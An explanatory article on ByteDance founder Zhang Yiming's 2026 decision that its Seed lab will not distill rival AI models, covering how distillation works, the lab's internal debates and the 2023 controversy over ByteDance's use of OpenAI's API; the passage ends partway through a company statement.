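# ByteDance's refusal to distill rival AI models

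## ByteDance, its Seed lab and what distillation is

In late July 2026 Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese internet company ByteDance, told the company's AI research team, Seed, that it would not use distillation to improve its models, even if that left it behind its Chinese competitors for a while. Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, and Zhang meant the outputs of other companies' models. The Information's *ByteDance’s Founder Rules Out Distillation on AI Models* broke the story on 5 August. A day later the Chinese state-backed outlet The Paper published its own account, which reached English readers through Reuters' *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation The Paper reports*. The story drew notice because Washington and leading US AI companies had accused Chinese developers of using distillation to copy American models. ByteDance was an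 odd case. Semafor's *ByteDance forbids distillation of rival AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, had not named ByteDance among the firms it accused, and that smaller Chinese labs had already overtaken ByteDance's best models.

### The company and its people

ByteDance is based in Beijing and best known abroad for the video app TikTok. Zhang founded it in 2012. In a 2021 letter to staff, which ByteDance published, he announced that he would step down as chief executive at the end of that year, hand the job to his co-founder Liang Rubo, and turn to long-term strategy. He complained that he had followed machine learning closely until 2017 but had since found too little time for it, so he sometimes struggled to keep up in technical meetings.

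Osawa, in *Zhang Yiming Still Oversees ByteDance, Despite Stepping Back*, reported that Zhang no longer had a management title or a board seat but still joined the other executives' meetings and group chats. His interest in AI seems to have drawn him closer again. *张一鸣罕见现身，字节要干把大的* (陈 and 阳, 2026) cites a report in The Paper that he has regularly attended reviews by Seed's core technical team since the second half of 2025. An employee of Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, told 陈 and 阳 that Zhang is mostly outside China and that no department gets more of his attention than AI. *字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型* (陈 and 高, 2026), published by the business outlet LatePost, reported that he personally recruited Guo Daya, a core researcher at the Chinese lab DeepSeek, to lead Seed's work on coding. Zhang holds no office that would let him formally issue a ban, but Seed's staff had good reason to treat his remarks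 as one.

李 (2026) reported in *张一鸣定调后，字节开了一场全员会！* that Liang, the chief executive, took the same position at an all-staff meeting on 6 August, saying that ByteDance would go on developing its own language models and accept being behind in the short term.

ByteDance set up Seed in early 2023, after the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT, with Zhu Wenjia as its first head. In February 2025 the company hired Wu Yonghui, who had spent 17 years at Google, to report directly to Liang, and several team leaders moved from Zhu to Wu at the same time, according to South China Morning Post's *ByteDance restructures AI division, hiring new expert from Google amid DeepSeek pressure*. By August 2026 陈 and 高 described Wu as Seed's head, and he and Zhang jointly called the July meeting. Zhu stayed, and 王 (2026), in *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！*, describes him as a manager responsible for post-training. Post-training is the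 later stages of training, which shape a model's skills and behaviour after pre-training, the first and largest stage, has exposed it to vast amounts of data. Zhu explained the policy in public in December 2026.

Seed is separate from ByteDance's other businesses. 邓 and 张 (2026) reported in *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* that its head answers to top management and its staff have their own incentive scheme in "Doubao shares". Since early 2025, Seed has had a long-term research unit, Seed Edge, whose members have no performance reviews. ByteDance Seed says it has laboratories in China, Singapore and the United States, and that more than 50 applications run on its models.

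The most important of those applications is Doubao, a consumer chatbot with more than 200 million daily users, according to 陈 and 高. ByteDance uses the same name for the underlying models, such as Doubao-Seed-2.0, which it launched on 14 February 2026 according to Caixin Global (2026). Seed builds the models, and other teams sell them. Zhao Qi runs the Doubao product team, which absorbed the team behind the office software Feishu on 30 July 2026. Tan Dai runs the unit that markets models and cloud services to businesses, including those of Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud arm. If Seed falls behind, Zhao and Tan have to explain it to customers. Liang told the August meeting that leading foreign developers had widened their lead in language models, though Seedance, Seed's video generator, was still among the best in the world.

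ByteDance is also the only major Chinese AI company whose language models are nearly all closed, while its peers concentrate on open ones, according to 杨 (2026), *消息称张一鸣反对通过蒸馏手段来提升字节 AI 模型能力*, a Chinese summary of The Information's story. People can use a closed model only through its maker's app or its API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model and receives answers. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters the maker has released, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. ByteDance's exceptions include Seed-OSS-36B, a mid-sized reasoning model whose weights Seed released in 2025, as VentureBeat reported, and Ouro, a small experimental model that researchers at Seed Edge released that October. ByteDance can therefore download its rivals' best models and run them on its own servers, where no one outside would see what it did with them, while they can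 reach its main models only through ByteDance's own service.

### How distillation works

The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), a paper by three researchers at Google. A very large network, or a group of networks whose predictions are averaged, gives better answers than a small network but costs too much to run for millions of users. The researchers therefore trained a small network, the student, to imitate the large one, the teacher.

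A network that chooses among several options first gives each option a score, $z_i$. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the "temperature", normally 1. In a language model, the options are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next in a text.

The labels used in ordinary training identify only the correct option. Hinton and colleagues pointed out that a trained network's probabilities for the wrong options also contain information. An image classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it will make that mistake far more often than it mistakes one for a carrot, and that pattern reflects what the network has learned about cars, trucks and vegetables. These probabilities are usually so small that they barely affect training, but raising the temperature makes them larger.

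Suppose a teacher has to continue "The cat sat on the" and can choose among three words.

| Next word | Teacher's score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 6 | 0.879 | 0.547 |
| sofa | 4 | 0.119 | 0.331 |
| moon | 0 | 0.002 | 0.122 |

The ranking is the same in both columns, but the teacher gives "mat" about 400 times the probability of "moon" at temperature 1 and only about four and a half times at temperature 4.

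The student then trains on a weighted sum of two errors:

$$L = \lambda\,T^2\Big(-\sum_i p_i^{(T)}\log q_i^{(T)}\Big) + (1-\lambda)\Big(-\log q_c^{(1)}\Big)$$

$p$ stands for the teacher's probabilities, $q$ for the student's, $c$ for the correct word and $\lambda$ for the weight on imitation. The raised number in brackets is the temperature. The first error is smallest when the student's softened probabilities equal the teacher's. The second is the ordinary penalty for giving the correct word too little probability. The factor $T^2$ offsets the effect of a higher temperature, which shrinks the training signal from the soft targets by roughly that amount. Hinton and colleagues got their best results when they gave the correct answer much less weight than the teacher's probabilities. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) uses the same kind of combination for image classifiers.

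An untrained student might give each of the three words a probability of one third. If it trains only on the fact that "mat" is correct, the slopes of the error with respect to its scores for "mat", "sofa" and "moon" are −0.67, +0.33 and +0.33. Training raises the score of "mat" and lowers the other two equally, as if they were equally bad guesses. If the only target is the teacher's probabilities at temperature 4, the slopes are −0.85, +0.01 and +0.85. Training then lowers "moon" sharply but barely changes "sofa", so the student learns from a single example that cats also sit on sofas.

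Hinton and colleagues showed how much a student can learn from a teacher's probabilities in a test on handwritten digits. A small student network made 146 errors when it trained alone and 74 when it also had to match the teacher's probabilities; the teacher made 67. They then removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they corrected one parameter, the student's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to other digits.

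The arguments about ByteDance and its rivals concern a simpler procedure, in which the student trains on text that the teacher wrote. It goes roughly like this:

1. The developer collects prompts that cover the skills it wants, such as mathematics problems, programming tasks or research questions.
2. It sends them to the teacher and stores what comes back. That may be a plain answer, a reasoning trace (the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer) or a record of tool use, with each command the model issued and each result it received.
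3. It throws out the failures, for example by running the code or checking the final number.
4. It trains the student to predict the stored text one token at a time, just as it would with text by human authors.

The developer never needs the teacher's probabilities, because the text is itself a sample from them. If the teacher in the example completed the sentence a thousand times at temperature 1, it would write "mat" about 879 times, "sofa" about 119 times and "moon" about twice. A student trained on all thousand sentences would face, on average, the same error as one trained on the teacher's probabilities at temperature 1. Training on text is less efficient, though. Each sentence shows only one choice, so it takes a lot of text to convey what a short list of probabilities would, and rare options may never turn up. Step 3 makes up for some of this, since the student imitates only the teacher's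 better work.

Reasoning traces are especially useful for distillation. A trace may give the student model thousands of tokens showing how to solve a hard problem, while a bare answer gives it only a few, which reveal little about the method. According to 杨's summary of The Information's story, distillation saves time and computing power because a new model can learn an existing model's reasoning steps directly.

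A student model of any size can be trained on a teacher's text, though news reports, including Reuters', often describe the student as the smaller model, as it was in the classic setting. The two models can also divide words into tokens differently, which would hinder a direct comparison of their probabilities. The student doesn't have to learn everything from its teacher. The Seed researchers who argued for distillation in 2025 wanted to supplement ByteDance's own pre-training with answers from American models, according to Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern*, an English account of a report by the Chinese technology journalist Luo Yihang.

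In on-policy distillation, the student model writes first. The teacher then assigns a probability to each token the student chose, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's where the two differ. This requires access to the teacher's probabilities, so it suits a company's own models and open-weight models far better than a closed model that returns only text.

### What counts as distilling a rival

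ByteDance has not given up all distillation. Luo reported that Seed's researchers may use ByteDance's own models as teachers, which is self-distillation, and TechNode noted that the original story did not mention a companywide ban on every form of the technique. The company has not given up synthetic data either, meaning training data that a model wrote. VentureBeat listed a version of Seed-OSS-36B "with synthetic data" among the models that Seed released. In his December talk, Zhu cited industry guesses that the leading American labs pre-train on close to 200 trillion tokens, at least half of them synthetic. Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips, Shuns Shortcuts in Race* (2026) attributes the estimate to Seed itself. Zhu added that a lab might have to generate about 1,000 trillion tokens to get 100 trillion usable ones, because most of the output is not good enough.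 A rival's outputs are tempting partly because the rival has already paid to build a model that writes better ones.

To distill a rival's closed model, a developer needs accounts with the supplier, which can monitor the traffic and cut it off. Suppliers' terms of service also commonly forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models. A developer can distill an open-weight model without an account or monitoring by the supplier, subject to the model's licence. For these reasons, some at Seed proposed distilling only open-weight models, but by Luo's account Zhang turned them down. The policy Luo describes therefore goes further than the suppliers' terms require.

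A developer can also train on a competitor's output without intending to. People have been posting chatbot answers on the web since late 2022, so a developer that gathers web pages for pre-training collects some of those answers even if it never sends the competitor a request. Other cases fall between accidental and deliberate. An annotator paid to write example answers may paste in a chatbot's instead, and Luo reported that ByteDance tested its models for signs of this in 2023. A data supplier could do the same on a larger scale, and Zhu said in December that Seed spends heavily on bought data. *张一鸣定调坚持自研后，字节开了一场全员会* (吕, 2026) reports that Seed now looks for unusual API use and filters data from open models more strictly, to stop its researchers from slipping other companies' outputs into training sets. These checks can catch a researcher who sends thousands of prompts to a rival's API,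 but they are much less likely to detect a paragraph that an annotator copied from a phone.

### Timeline

- **Early 2023:** ByteDance sets up Seed.
- **April 2023:** ByteDance introduces checks on the use of OpenAI's GPT API, and its model team then bars GPT-written material from training data, by Luo's later account.
- **December 2023:** The Verge reports that ByteDance has used OpenAI's technology to develop its own model, in an article that techyes.pages.dev (2023) reproduces.
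- **January 2025:** DeepSeek releases its reasoning model R1, and Seed holds the first of three major internal debates on distillation.
- **February 2025:** Wu Yonghui joins Seed from Google.
- **August 2025:** Seed publishes the weights of Seed-OSS-36B.
- **Around the turn of 2026:** Seed debates distillation again as American labs install Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies cannot buy.
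- **14 February 2026:** ByteDance launches Doubao-Seed-2.0.
- **July 2026:** The Chinese lab Moonshot AI releases the open-weight model Kimi K3, which sets off the third debate.
- **Late July 2026:** Zhang rules out distillation at a meeting of all Seed staff.
- **5 August 2026:** The Information reports Zhang's remarks.
- **6 August 2026:** The Paper and Luo publish their accounts, and Liang repeats the commitment to in-house development at an all-staff meeting.
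- **3 December 2026:** Zhu explains the policy in public at a ByteDance scholarship ceremony.

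## Accounts from inside ByteDance of the July 2026 meeting

Nearly everything outsiders know about the July meeting comes from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters. Five outlets published accounts with inside sources, one on 5 August 2026 and four the next day, and most other coverage repeats them. All five report that Zhang ruled out distillation and was willing to be worse off in the short term as a result. But the accounts are less independent than they look, and several details that later commentators treat as settled come from a single article.

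### The five reports

The Information first reported the story, citing two ByteDance employees. Drecksler (2026), in *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming rules out distillation on its AI models*, adds that both were at the meeting. According to 杨's summary, other leaders first explained why the company would not use distillation to get ahead, and then Zhang, who had rarely spoken at Seed's meetings, joined in. He said ByteDance "should be willing to sacrifice some short-term gains for longer-term goals", in the wording Pekingnology quotes from the story, but did not explain what the goals were. The employees also described a long-running argument within Seed that intensified whenever a Chinese competitor released a strong open model. They said people at the company saw the refusal to distill as one reason its language models trailed those of other Chinese labs.

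Three Chinese accounts were out by early afternoon on 6 August. The financial site Wallstreetcn carried The Paper's report at 13:28, the tech outlet Guixingren posted Luo's article at 13:30, and Beijing News followed at 13:54. The timing fits a possible company briefing in response to The Information, though none of the three mentions one.

The Paper and *张一鸣：字节seed不会依赖AI蒸馏技术改进模型*, the Beijing News report (罗, 2026), both credited ByteDance insiders. The two articles contain the same remark about delayed gratification and an identical sentence about a ban on distilling open-source models. The reporters probably spoke to one person or worked from one prepared text, so it is safer to count the articles as a single source. The Paper's passages on Zhang's usual silence at Seed meetings, and on the recurring argument there, closely match The Information's story of the day before. The Paper adds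 to that story the talk of delayed gratification and leaderboards, the claim that distillation gets in the way of real long-term breakthroughs, and the news of an internal ban with checks on API use. Reuters had no source of its own.

Luo's article, *字节 Seed 为什么不蒸馏别的模型？* ("Why doesn't ByteDance's Seed distill other models?"), relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. It is the most detailed of the five accounts and clearly the most sympathetic. Luo concludes that distillation can bring a model to the frontier but can't make a lab a frontier lab. Luo's sources knew a good deal about Seed's internal arguments, but the article presents those arguments from the winning side's point of view.

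LatePost published last, on the evening of 6 August. 陈 and 高 describe their list of Zhang's remarks as exclusive and name no source for it, though elsewhere in the article they quote several people at ByteDance or close to Seed. Little in the list overlaps with the other reports, so they probably had their own source.

LatePost also gives the best clue to the date. 陈 and 高 put the meeting two weeks before their article, or about 23 July. Luo put it a month before The Information's story, but that is probably a loose rendering of "last month", because Luo also says Zhang was responding to the success of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was released on 16 July according to *反蒸馏*, a commentary on the affair by Hu Zhe (2026). So Zhang probably spoke about a week after K3's release, and within days of the White House's accusation on 22 July that Moonshot had distilled an Anthropic model to make K3.

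### What Zhang told the staff

According to 陈 and 高, Zhang spent much of the talk reassuring the staff. He told them that training large models is hard and that they did not need to be so anxious. He would accept models that lagged the industry for some time. He wanted the team to aim for the upper limit of intelligence, and he hoped that Seed's models would join the world's first tier. He also promised that ByteDance, which had already spent heavily on AI, would spend more.

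He then said that distillation can improve a model's results in the short term but amounts to copying what Claude can already do. In his view, a lab that relies on it can keep getting closer to Claude but will find it very hard to overtake Claude. He wanted Seed to build its advantage at a more basic level.

This argument has some merit, because imitation alone does not train a student model to write better answers than its teacher's. But if Luo's account of the debates is right, the researchers who wanted to distill meant to keep Seed's own pre-training and use the outputs of stronger models only to fill gaps. Seed could still have trained further by other means afterwards. The closest thing to a reply is the remark in The Paper that distillation interferes with real long-term breakthroughs. Neither The Paper nor Beijing News explains how, and Zhu offered an explanation only in December.

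The table lists the main remarks on distillation with the people behind them.

| Zhang's reported remark | Reported by | Source given |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance should give up some short-term gains for longer-term goals | The Information; also in The Paper and Luo | Two employees at the meeting |
| Model building calls for delayed gratification; a lab should not use others' outputs for a passing leaderboard rank | The Paper, 罗 | Company insiders, possibly one person |
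| Distillation interferes with real long-term breakthroughs | The Paper, 罗 | The same |
| Seed can accept being behind for a time | The Information, 陈 and 高, Luo, 罗 | At least two separate sets of sources |
| Distilling Claude can only bring a lab close to it | 陈 and 高 | None named |
| Seed may distill neither closed nor open-weight models | Luo | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |

The best-supported part of these accounts is Zhang's willingness to be behind. Luo's version is the bluntest: "We can accept being temporarily behind, but do not distill." Luo's source said Zhang had told people at Seed this several times. This is slightly at odds with The Information's report that he seldom spoke at Seed's meetings, but he may have said it in smaller groups.

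The remark about leaderboards was relevant to researchers who were judged on test scores. Zhang Chi, who worked on mathematics models at Seed for about a year from early 2025, said in an interview for Into Asia's *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab* that the atmosphere was fairly relaxed but "everyone is basically benchmaxxing", meaning that they tuned models to score well on standard tests. Each team leader was responsible for particular tests, and a team that fell short could expect a worse evaluation. He thought the good scores did not carry over to real use. Researchers in that position have an obvious motive to distill, since a few weeks of training on a stronger model's answers might raise their scores. The founder's permission to fall behind would mean little to them unless the evaluations changed too, and no such change appears in the five reports.

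Zhang also talked about coding, the skill on which rivals had recently gained most. 陈 and 高 report that he called it a key direction and wanted ByteDance to pool the resources of Volcano Engine, Feishu and Doubao for it, to gain an advantage in computing power and data. But he warned staff not to base their direction entirely on coding. He saw it as one of several current fashions and saw bigger opportunities elsewhere.

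He praised the video generator Seedance as distinctive and technically ahead, and encouraged Seed to build models with their own character and not just follow the leaders. Seedance's history may explain why he chose it as the example. In 2025, according to 陈 and 高, most developers of video models thought that larger pre-training runs would bring little further improvement, and were shifting their effort to post-training. The Seedance team instead put more money and computing power into pre-training and worked on it for almost a year. Seedance 2.0, a model with 200 billion parameters, came out in February 2026 and soon gained a reputation as the best video model in the world.

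陈 and 高 report that ByteDance was considering a similar bet on language, a model with more than 5 trillion parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion. The plan was at an early stage, and a person close to Seed compared it to gambling. Seedance's success is weaker evidence for the plan than it may seem, because a video model needs far fewer resources. Seedance's core algorithm team had only a dozen or so people. A language model of 5 trillion parameters would need much more data and engineering, and close cooperation among departments that had been used to competing.

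### The first debate: DeepSeek R1

Luo wrote that Seed had argued over distillation at least three times since the start of 2025, more seriously than before. Hu points out that only one outlet reported these episodes and that outsiders can't cross-check them. There is much stronger evidence that some such argument took place. The employees in The Information's report described it, and 陈 and 高 heard of fierce discussions and of senior executives who feared that distillation would harm Seed. Zhu confirmed it under his own name in December. According to 邓 and 张, he said that Seed had discussed distillation as the easiest way to get a fairly strong model out within months, and had decided against it. He did not describe separate rounds of discussion.

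The first of Luo's three came in January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with strong results and a low reported training cost. According to Luo, researchers at Seed thought they at least matched DeepSeek in talent, computing power and research ability, but their own model reasoned less well. Zhang Chi's recollections support this part of the story. He told Into Asia that by December 2024 the team believed it had caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o, at least by its own standard.

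People in the industry were guessing that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from American models. Nobody had proved it, and Luo stresses that the only support since then has been Anthropic's one-sided accusation. Even so, some researchers at Seed argued that if competitors could improve so quickly this way, Seed should do the same in moderation. They proposed adding outputs from the leading closed American models to Seed's training data to improve its reasoning and general performance, an idea Luo compares to a fast-acting tonic. They didn't want to replace Seed's pre-training or build a whole model on someone else's work.

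Seed rejected it. Luo does not name the person who decided. Hu thinks it was probably Zhang, because Zhang was already sitting in on Seed's technical reviews. That inference is weak for January 2025, since he reportedly began attending regularly in the second half of that year. Zhu was still running Seed in January, and Wu had not yet arrived from Google.

Gao Yunyi (2026) tells the story with more confidence than Luo did. In *赌注十万亿*, an article for the technology site Leiphone, Gao calls the three episodes "mutinies" and says Zhang personally put down each one. According to Gao, Zhang rejected the first proposal because he wanted Seed to learn how to think, not to imitate R1's rambling. Gao gives no source for this, and it doesn't match Luo's account, in which the intended teachers were closed American models. Gao also quotes an unnamed executive at another large Chinese technology company,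 who said that ByteDance had distilled at first and that Zhang later decided against it. The executive was an outsider repeating hearsay, so the quotation shows little more than what competitors believed.

According to Zhang Chi, the whole department was working on reinforcement learning when he joined in early 2025, to build its own reasoning model. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Seed therefore had another, slower way to respond to R1.

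### The second debate: the chip gap

The next proposal was about hardware. Around the end of 2025, leading American labs began installing large numbers of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US export controls kept from Chinese labs. ByteDance relied heavily on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with those controls. Luo wrote that ByteDance had trained even Seedance 2.0 on large numbers of H20s. Luo also wrote, without giving a source or method, that the H20's overall training performance was one fiftieth that of the B200, a Blackwell chip. Pekingnology replaced the figure with "only a fraction" and left open whether the ratio holds for different kinds of work.

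Researchers at Seed linked the new chips to a jump in the reasoning, coding and scientific ability of American models. They could not buy the chips, so some proposed making up for the shortage with data. If a stronger model showed which methods worked, Seed could use its limited training resources on those and skip much of the search for them. Hu describes a rival's finished reasoning as a solid form of computing power that somebody has already used.

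A rough calculation shows why this appealed to them. Suppose a model writes $n$ tokens per attempt at a hard problem and succeeds in a fraction $p$ of its attempts. On average it has to write

$$\frac{n}{p}$$

tokens for each correct solution. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens and Seed's own model succeeds once in 40 tries, a usable solution costs 400,000 tokens. A stronger teacher that succeeds every other time needs only 20,000. With problems that Seed's model never solves, no amount of computing power spent on its own attempts will produce a solution to learn from, while a teacher may still supply one. If the teacher is a closed model behind an API, its owner's chips also do the work, and Seed pays only the price of the requests.

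The chip shortage was real, but less absolute in Zhang Chi's description than in Luo's. ByteDance reserved its fastest chips for its most important teams, such as pre-training and post-training, and the other teams had to make do with H20s. Zhang also knew that the company was buying B300s, another Blackwell chip, perhaps in international markets but not in mainland China. He thought Seed could complete one full round of training in about half a year, and he had heard a rumour that Google needed three months. At those rates, Seed would get two chances a year to correct its mistakes and Google would get four, so distilling a rival's model would be tempting even with decent chips.

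Luo's chronology is shaky here. The debate supposedly took place a year after the first, so around the turn of 2026. Yet Luo wrote that Seed's researchers were impressed by the progress from GPT-5.5 to Claude 4.8, and above all by Claude Fable 5. By Hu's dates, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and opened Fable 5 to the public on 1 July. Either the debate lasted half a year or Luo's sources mixed later impressions into it. Luo does describe a mood that spread gradually, which sounds less like a formal proposal made on a particular date. The Information reported that arguments flared up after strong Chinese open models came out, which fits this debate less well than the other two because its trigger was American hardware.

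The company's top leaders did not support the idea, and Luo counts it among the three proposals that ByteDance rejected. But Luo also wrote that it had nearly become the consensus within Seed. If that is right, management had refused twice without settling the matter, and much of Zhang's own research staff favored the idea when he spoke in July.

### The third debate: Kimi K3 and the open-weight compromise

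Kimi K3 was a bigger blow to Seed than R1 had been. Luo wrote that it competed with the leading closed American models in coding, tool use, deep research and other complex tasks. Moonshot was much smaller than ByteDance and had far less computing power, which made it difficult for Seed to keep blaming its chips.

More researchers were now calling for distillation. They wanted to use the best models systematically to generate large amounts of reasoning, code, tool-use records and solutions to complex tasks. They argued that Seed could quickly improve the skills that most affected leaderboard results and users' impressions, without copying everything a teacher model could do.

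Some proposed a compromise in which Seed would distill only the best open-weight models. They argued that distilling closed American models might break the suppliers' terms, bring public accusations and draw ByteDance into a geopolitical dispute. Using open-weight models would avoid most of these risks and still produce good training data.

According to Luo, Zhang refused this too, ruling out distillation of both closed and open-weight models. He said Seed could accept being behind for a while but would not close the gap by distilling competitors. Luo adds that the wavering over K3 was one reason for the meeting.

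This exchange is the clearest sign that Zhang objected to more than the legal and political risks, but Luo is the only source for it. The Paper and Beijing News do report a strict internal ban on distilling open-source models, which gives the ban some separate support, but neither mentions a compromise proposal or quotes Zhang on open models. In 陈 and 高's account, he talks about Claude, a closed model. If their date for the meeting is right, he answered only about a week after K3's release. That is enough time for an idea to win support in a worried lab, but hardly enough for a detailed plan. Luo doesn't say who proposed the compromise or whether anyone put it in writing.

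The compromise was also somewhat less safe than its supporters suggested. Hu calls it a zero-risk option because nobody in America could count the requests that ByteDance sent to its own copy of K3. But the White House was then accusing Moonshot of building K3 with outputs from Claude. Hu gives good reasons to doubt the accusation, including that K3 came out only two weeks after Fable 5 became publicly available. Officials who believed it could still have regarded a model distilled from K3 as an indirect copy of Claude.

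The compromise would also have done less to ease the chip shortage. The supplier's machines generate a closed model's answers, but ByteDance would have had to generate K3's on its own machines. In the example above, it would still have needed 20,000 tokens per solution instead of 400,000, but it would have had to run a 2.8-trillion-parameter model to generate them.

### The rule after the meeting

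Luo reported that after the meeting, Seed issued a new policy explicitly forbidding the distillation of K3 and other open-weight models. Seed enforces it with technical checks on API use and other means of tracing suspected cases. Together with Zhang's remarks, the policy bars distilling any competitor's model, closed or open. It also extends ByteDance's April 2023 rule, which by Luo's account covered only material from OpenAI's GPT models.

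Pekingnology's English account says explicitly that ByteDance may distill its own models. Luo's Chinese text is less definite. It says that all leading labs distill their own models and train on their own synthetic data, and that Seed refuses only to use other companies' models as teachers. The natural reading is that self-distillation is allowed, and Seed's published work supports this. Hu points out that Seed released Seed-OSS-36B both with and without synthetic instruction data, because such data might affect later research. Hu takes this as a sign that ByteDance is wary even of its own models' outputs, but the release also shows that Seed was training on synthetic data.

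On 5 August, when only The Information's story was out, Sunil (2026), in *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming says company won’t rely on AI distillation*, noted that Zhang and ByteDance had not said how the company would enforce the policy, whether it covered synthetic data from ByteDance's own smaller models, or on which benchmarks Zhang was prepared to do worse. Chinese reports the next day partly answered the first question. TechNode's caution that the original story described no companywide ban still applies. The Paper writes of a strict ban "inside ByteDance", while Luo describes the new policy as Seed's, and neither report makes clear whether it binds engineers in other departments who adapt models for their own products.

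Checks on requests to outside APIs would miss a copy of K3 on ByteDance's own servers. To find one, the company would have to look at its internal traffic or the jobs running on its machines. Even at half a byte per parameter, K3 needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a single AI chip holds. A researcher could hardly run it at scale without reserving a group of expensive chips, and ByteDance presumably knows who has reserved them. A smaller open-weight model would be much easier to hide.

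None of the five reports mentions a penalty for breaking the rule, a procedure for exceptions or a person who decides doubtful cases. There will be many doubtful cases, such as when a rival's model might grade Seed's answers without writing any of them, or help an engineer write code that Seed later trains on. Zhang accepted being behind for "some time" and, as far as anyone has reported, set no date for a review. Luo's wording implies that the checks cover past work as well as future work. Seed may therefore have found, or expected to find, that some of its researchers had already distilled rival models without permission, but no results have come out.

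## Documents and statements on ByteDance's 2023 ban

The rule Seed issued after the July 2026 meeting widened one from April 2023, when Seed was a few months old. If ByteDance barred GPT-written text from its training data that early, its refusal to distill predates the American accusations against Chinese developers. The evidence from 2023 is firmer in one respect than that on the July meeting, because a reporter saw internal documents at the time and three companies answered him on the record. The 2023 evidence is also less flattering to ByteDance than the accounts that circulated in 2026.

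### The Verge's report

The documents come from Alex Heath's *ByteDance is secretly using OpenAI’s tech to build a competitor*, which the American technology site The Verge published on 15 December 2023. Heath reported that ByteDance had relied on OpenAI's API in nearly every phase of developing its language model, then code-named Project Seed, including training and evaluation. ByteDance bought access through Microsoft. OpenAI's terms forbade customers from using outputs "to develop any artificial intelligence models that compete with our products and services", and Microsoft had the same policy. Project Seed's employees regularly hit their maximum allowance for API use.

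Heath also saw conversations on Lark, ByteDance's internal messaging platform, about how to "whitewash" the evidence through "data desensitization". The second phrase may sound worse than it is, since it usually means masking personal or commercially sensitive data, as AI Business' *TikTok Parent Allegedly Used OpenAI’s API to Build Rival Models* explained. Heath does not specify what the employees wanted to mask, but an engineer might remove signs of a chatbot's identity from its answers before training, such as a mention of its maker. "Whitewash" is harder to interpret innocently, but Heath quotes only that word and does not give the date or the writer's rank. Those details matter because such talk would be more serious among managers in the autumn than among a few engineers in February.

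The documents also included an order to stop. Heath wrote that "a few months ago" ByteDance told the team not to use GPT-generated text in "any stage of model development", around the time Chinese regulators approved the release of Doubao. Machine Heart, a Chinese AI news outlet, dates that approval to August 2023, so the order probably came in late summer. Heath described the use of OpenAI's platform as more brazen in Project Seed's early days, but he was told that staff were still using the API in ways that broke the terms, including to evaluate the model behind Doubao. A person with first-hand knowledge told him that people at ByteDance talked about keeping everything legal but "really just don't want to get caught".

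The Project Seed team was in a hurry to catch up with OpenAI. Fortune (2024) quotes Liang's complaint that GPT did not come up in ByteDance's half-yearly technical reviews until 2023, although OpenAI had released the first GPT model in 2018. According to Heath, the team had orders to match GPT-3.5 by the end of 2023 and GPT-4 by mid-2024. Small companies trying to catch up often trained on GPT's outputs. Naveen Rao, a vice-president at Databricks, a data company, told Heath that many start-ups were "just taking that risk", since neither OpenAI nor Microsoft had yet made an example of anyone. Large companies were more careful. At Google, a researcher had resigned in protest because colleagues tried to use ChatGPT conversations that people had uploaded to a website. Everyone Heath interviewed thought ByteDance's behavior was highly unusual for a company with its resources.

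Heath named Zhu Wenjia, then ByteDance's head of search, as Project Seed's leader. Zhu publicly explained the refusal to distill three years later. Heath also wrote that Zhang was following the project closely. This does not prove that either man knew about the GPT data, but Zhu led the team that received the order to stop, so he could probably resolve most of the uncertainty about what happened in 2023.

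### The companies' replies

OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account the same day. In a statement quoted in The Verge's *OpenAI suspends ByteDance’s account after it used GPT* (2023), OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix said that ByteDance's use of the API had been "minimal" but that OpenAI would investigate further. If it found violations, it would demand changes or close the account permanently. Hu points out that OpenAI never published a conclusion.

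Hu also notes that "minimal" use is hard to reconcile with employees repeatedly reaching their limits. TechNode (2023) reported that most of ByteDance's GPT use ran through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which may explain the mismatch if OpenAI counted only the requests it received directly. Employees could also have reached their limits without heavy use if the limits were low, and Heath doesn't say what they were.

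Microsoft handled most of ByteDance's traffic and presumably had better records of it than OpenAI, which suspended an account that carried the smaller part. Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw told Heath that customers had to apply for access and that the company had ways to detect misuse and cut off offenders. He did not comment on whether ByteDance had broken the rules, and Microsoft disclosed nothing about the traffic it handled.

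ByteDance gave several answers over the next few days that are hard to reconcile. Its spokesperson Jodi Seth told Heath that the company had used GPT-generated data to annotate the model early in Project Seed's development, and had removed it from its training data around mid-2023. She also said that Microsoft had licensed ByteDance to use the GPT APIs, that ByteDance used GPT in products outside China, and that Doubao ran on the company's own model.

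"Annotate" could mean that GPT sorted questions by topic, graded answers or wrote them, and only the last is distillation in the ordinary sense. But ByteDance could not have removed the data from its training data unless it had first put it there. Seth's answer is therefore an admission that ByteDance trained its models on GPT's outputs, though he did not say how much it used or what the models learned from it.

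Two days later, on Sunday 17 December, ByteDance sent Machine Heart a longer statement in four points:

1. Early in 2023, when the technical team was just starting on large models, some engineers used the GPT API in experimental research on a smaller model. ByteDance never planned to launch this model or used it externally, and the practice stopped after the company introduced checks on GPT API use in April.
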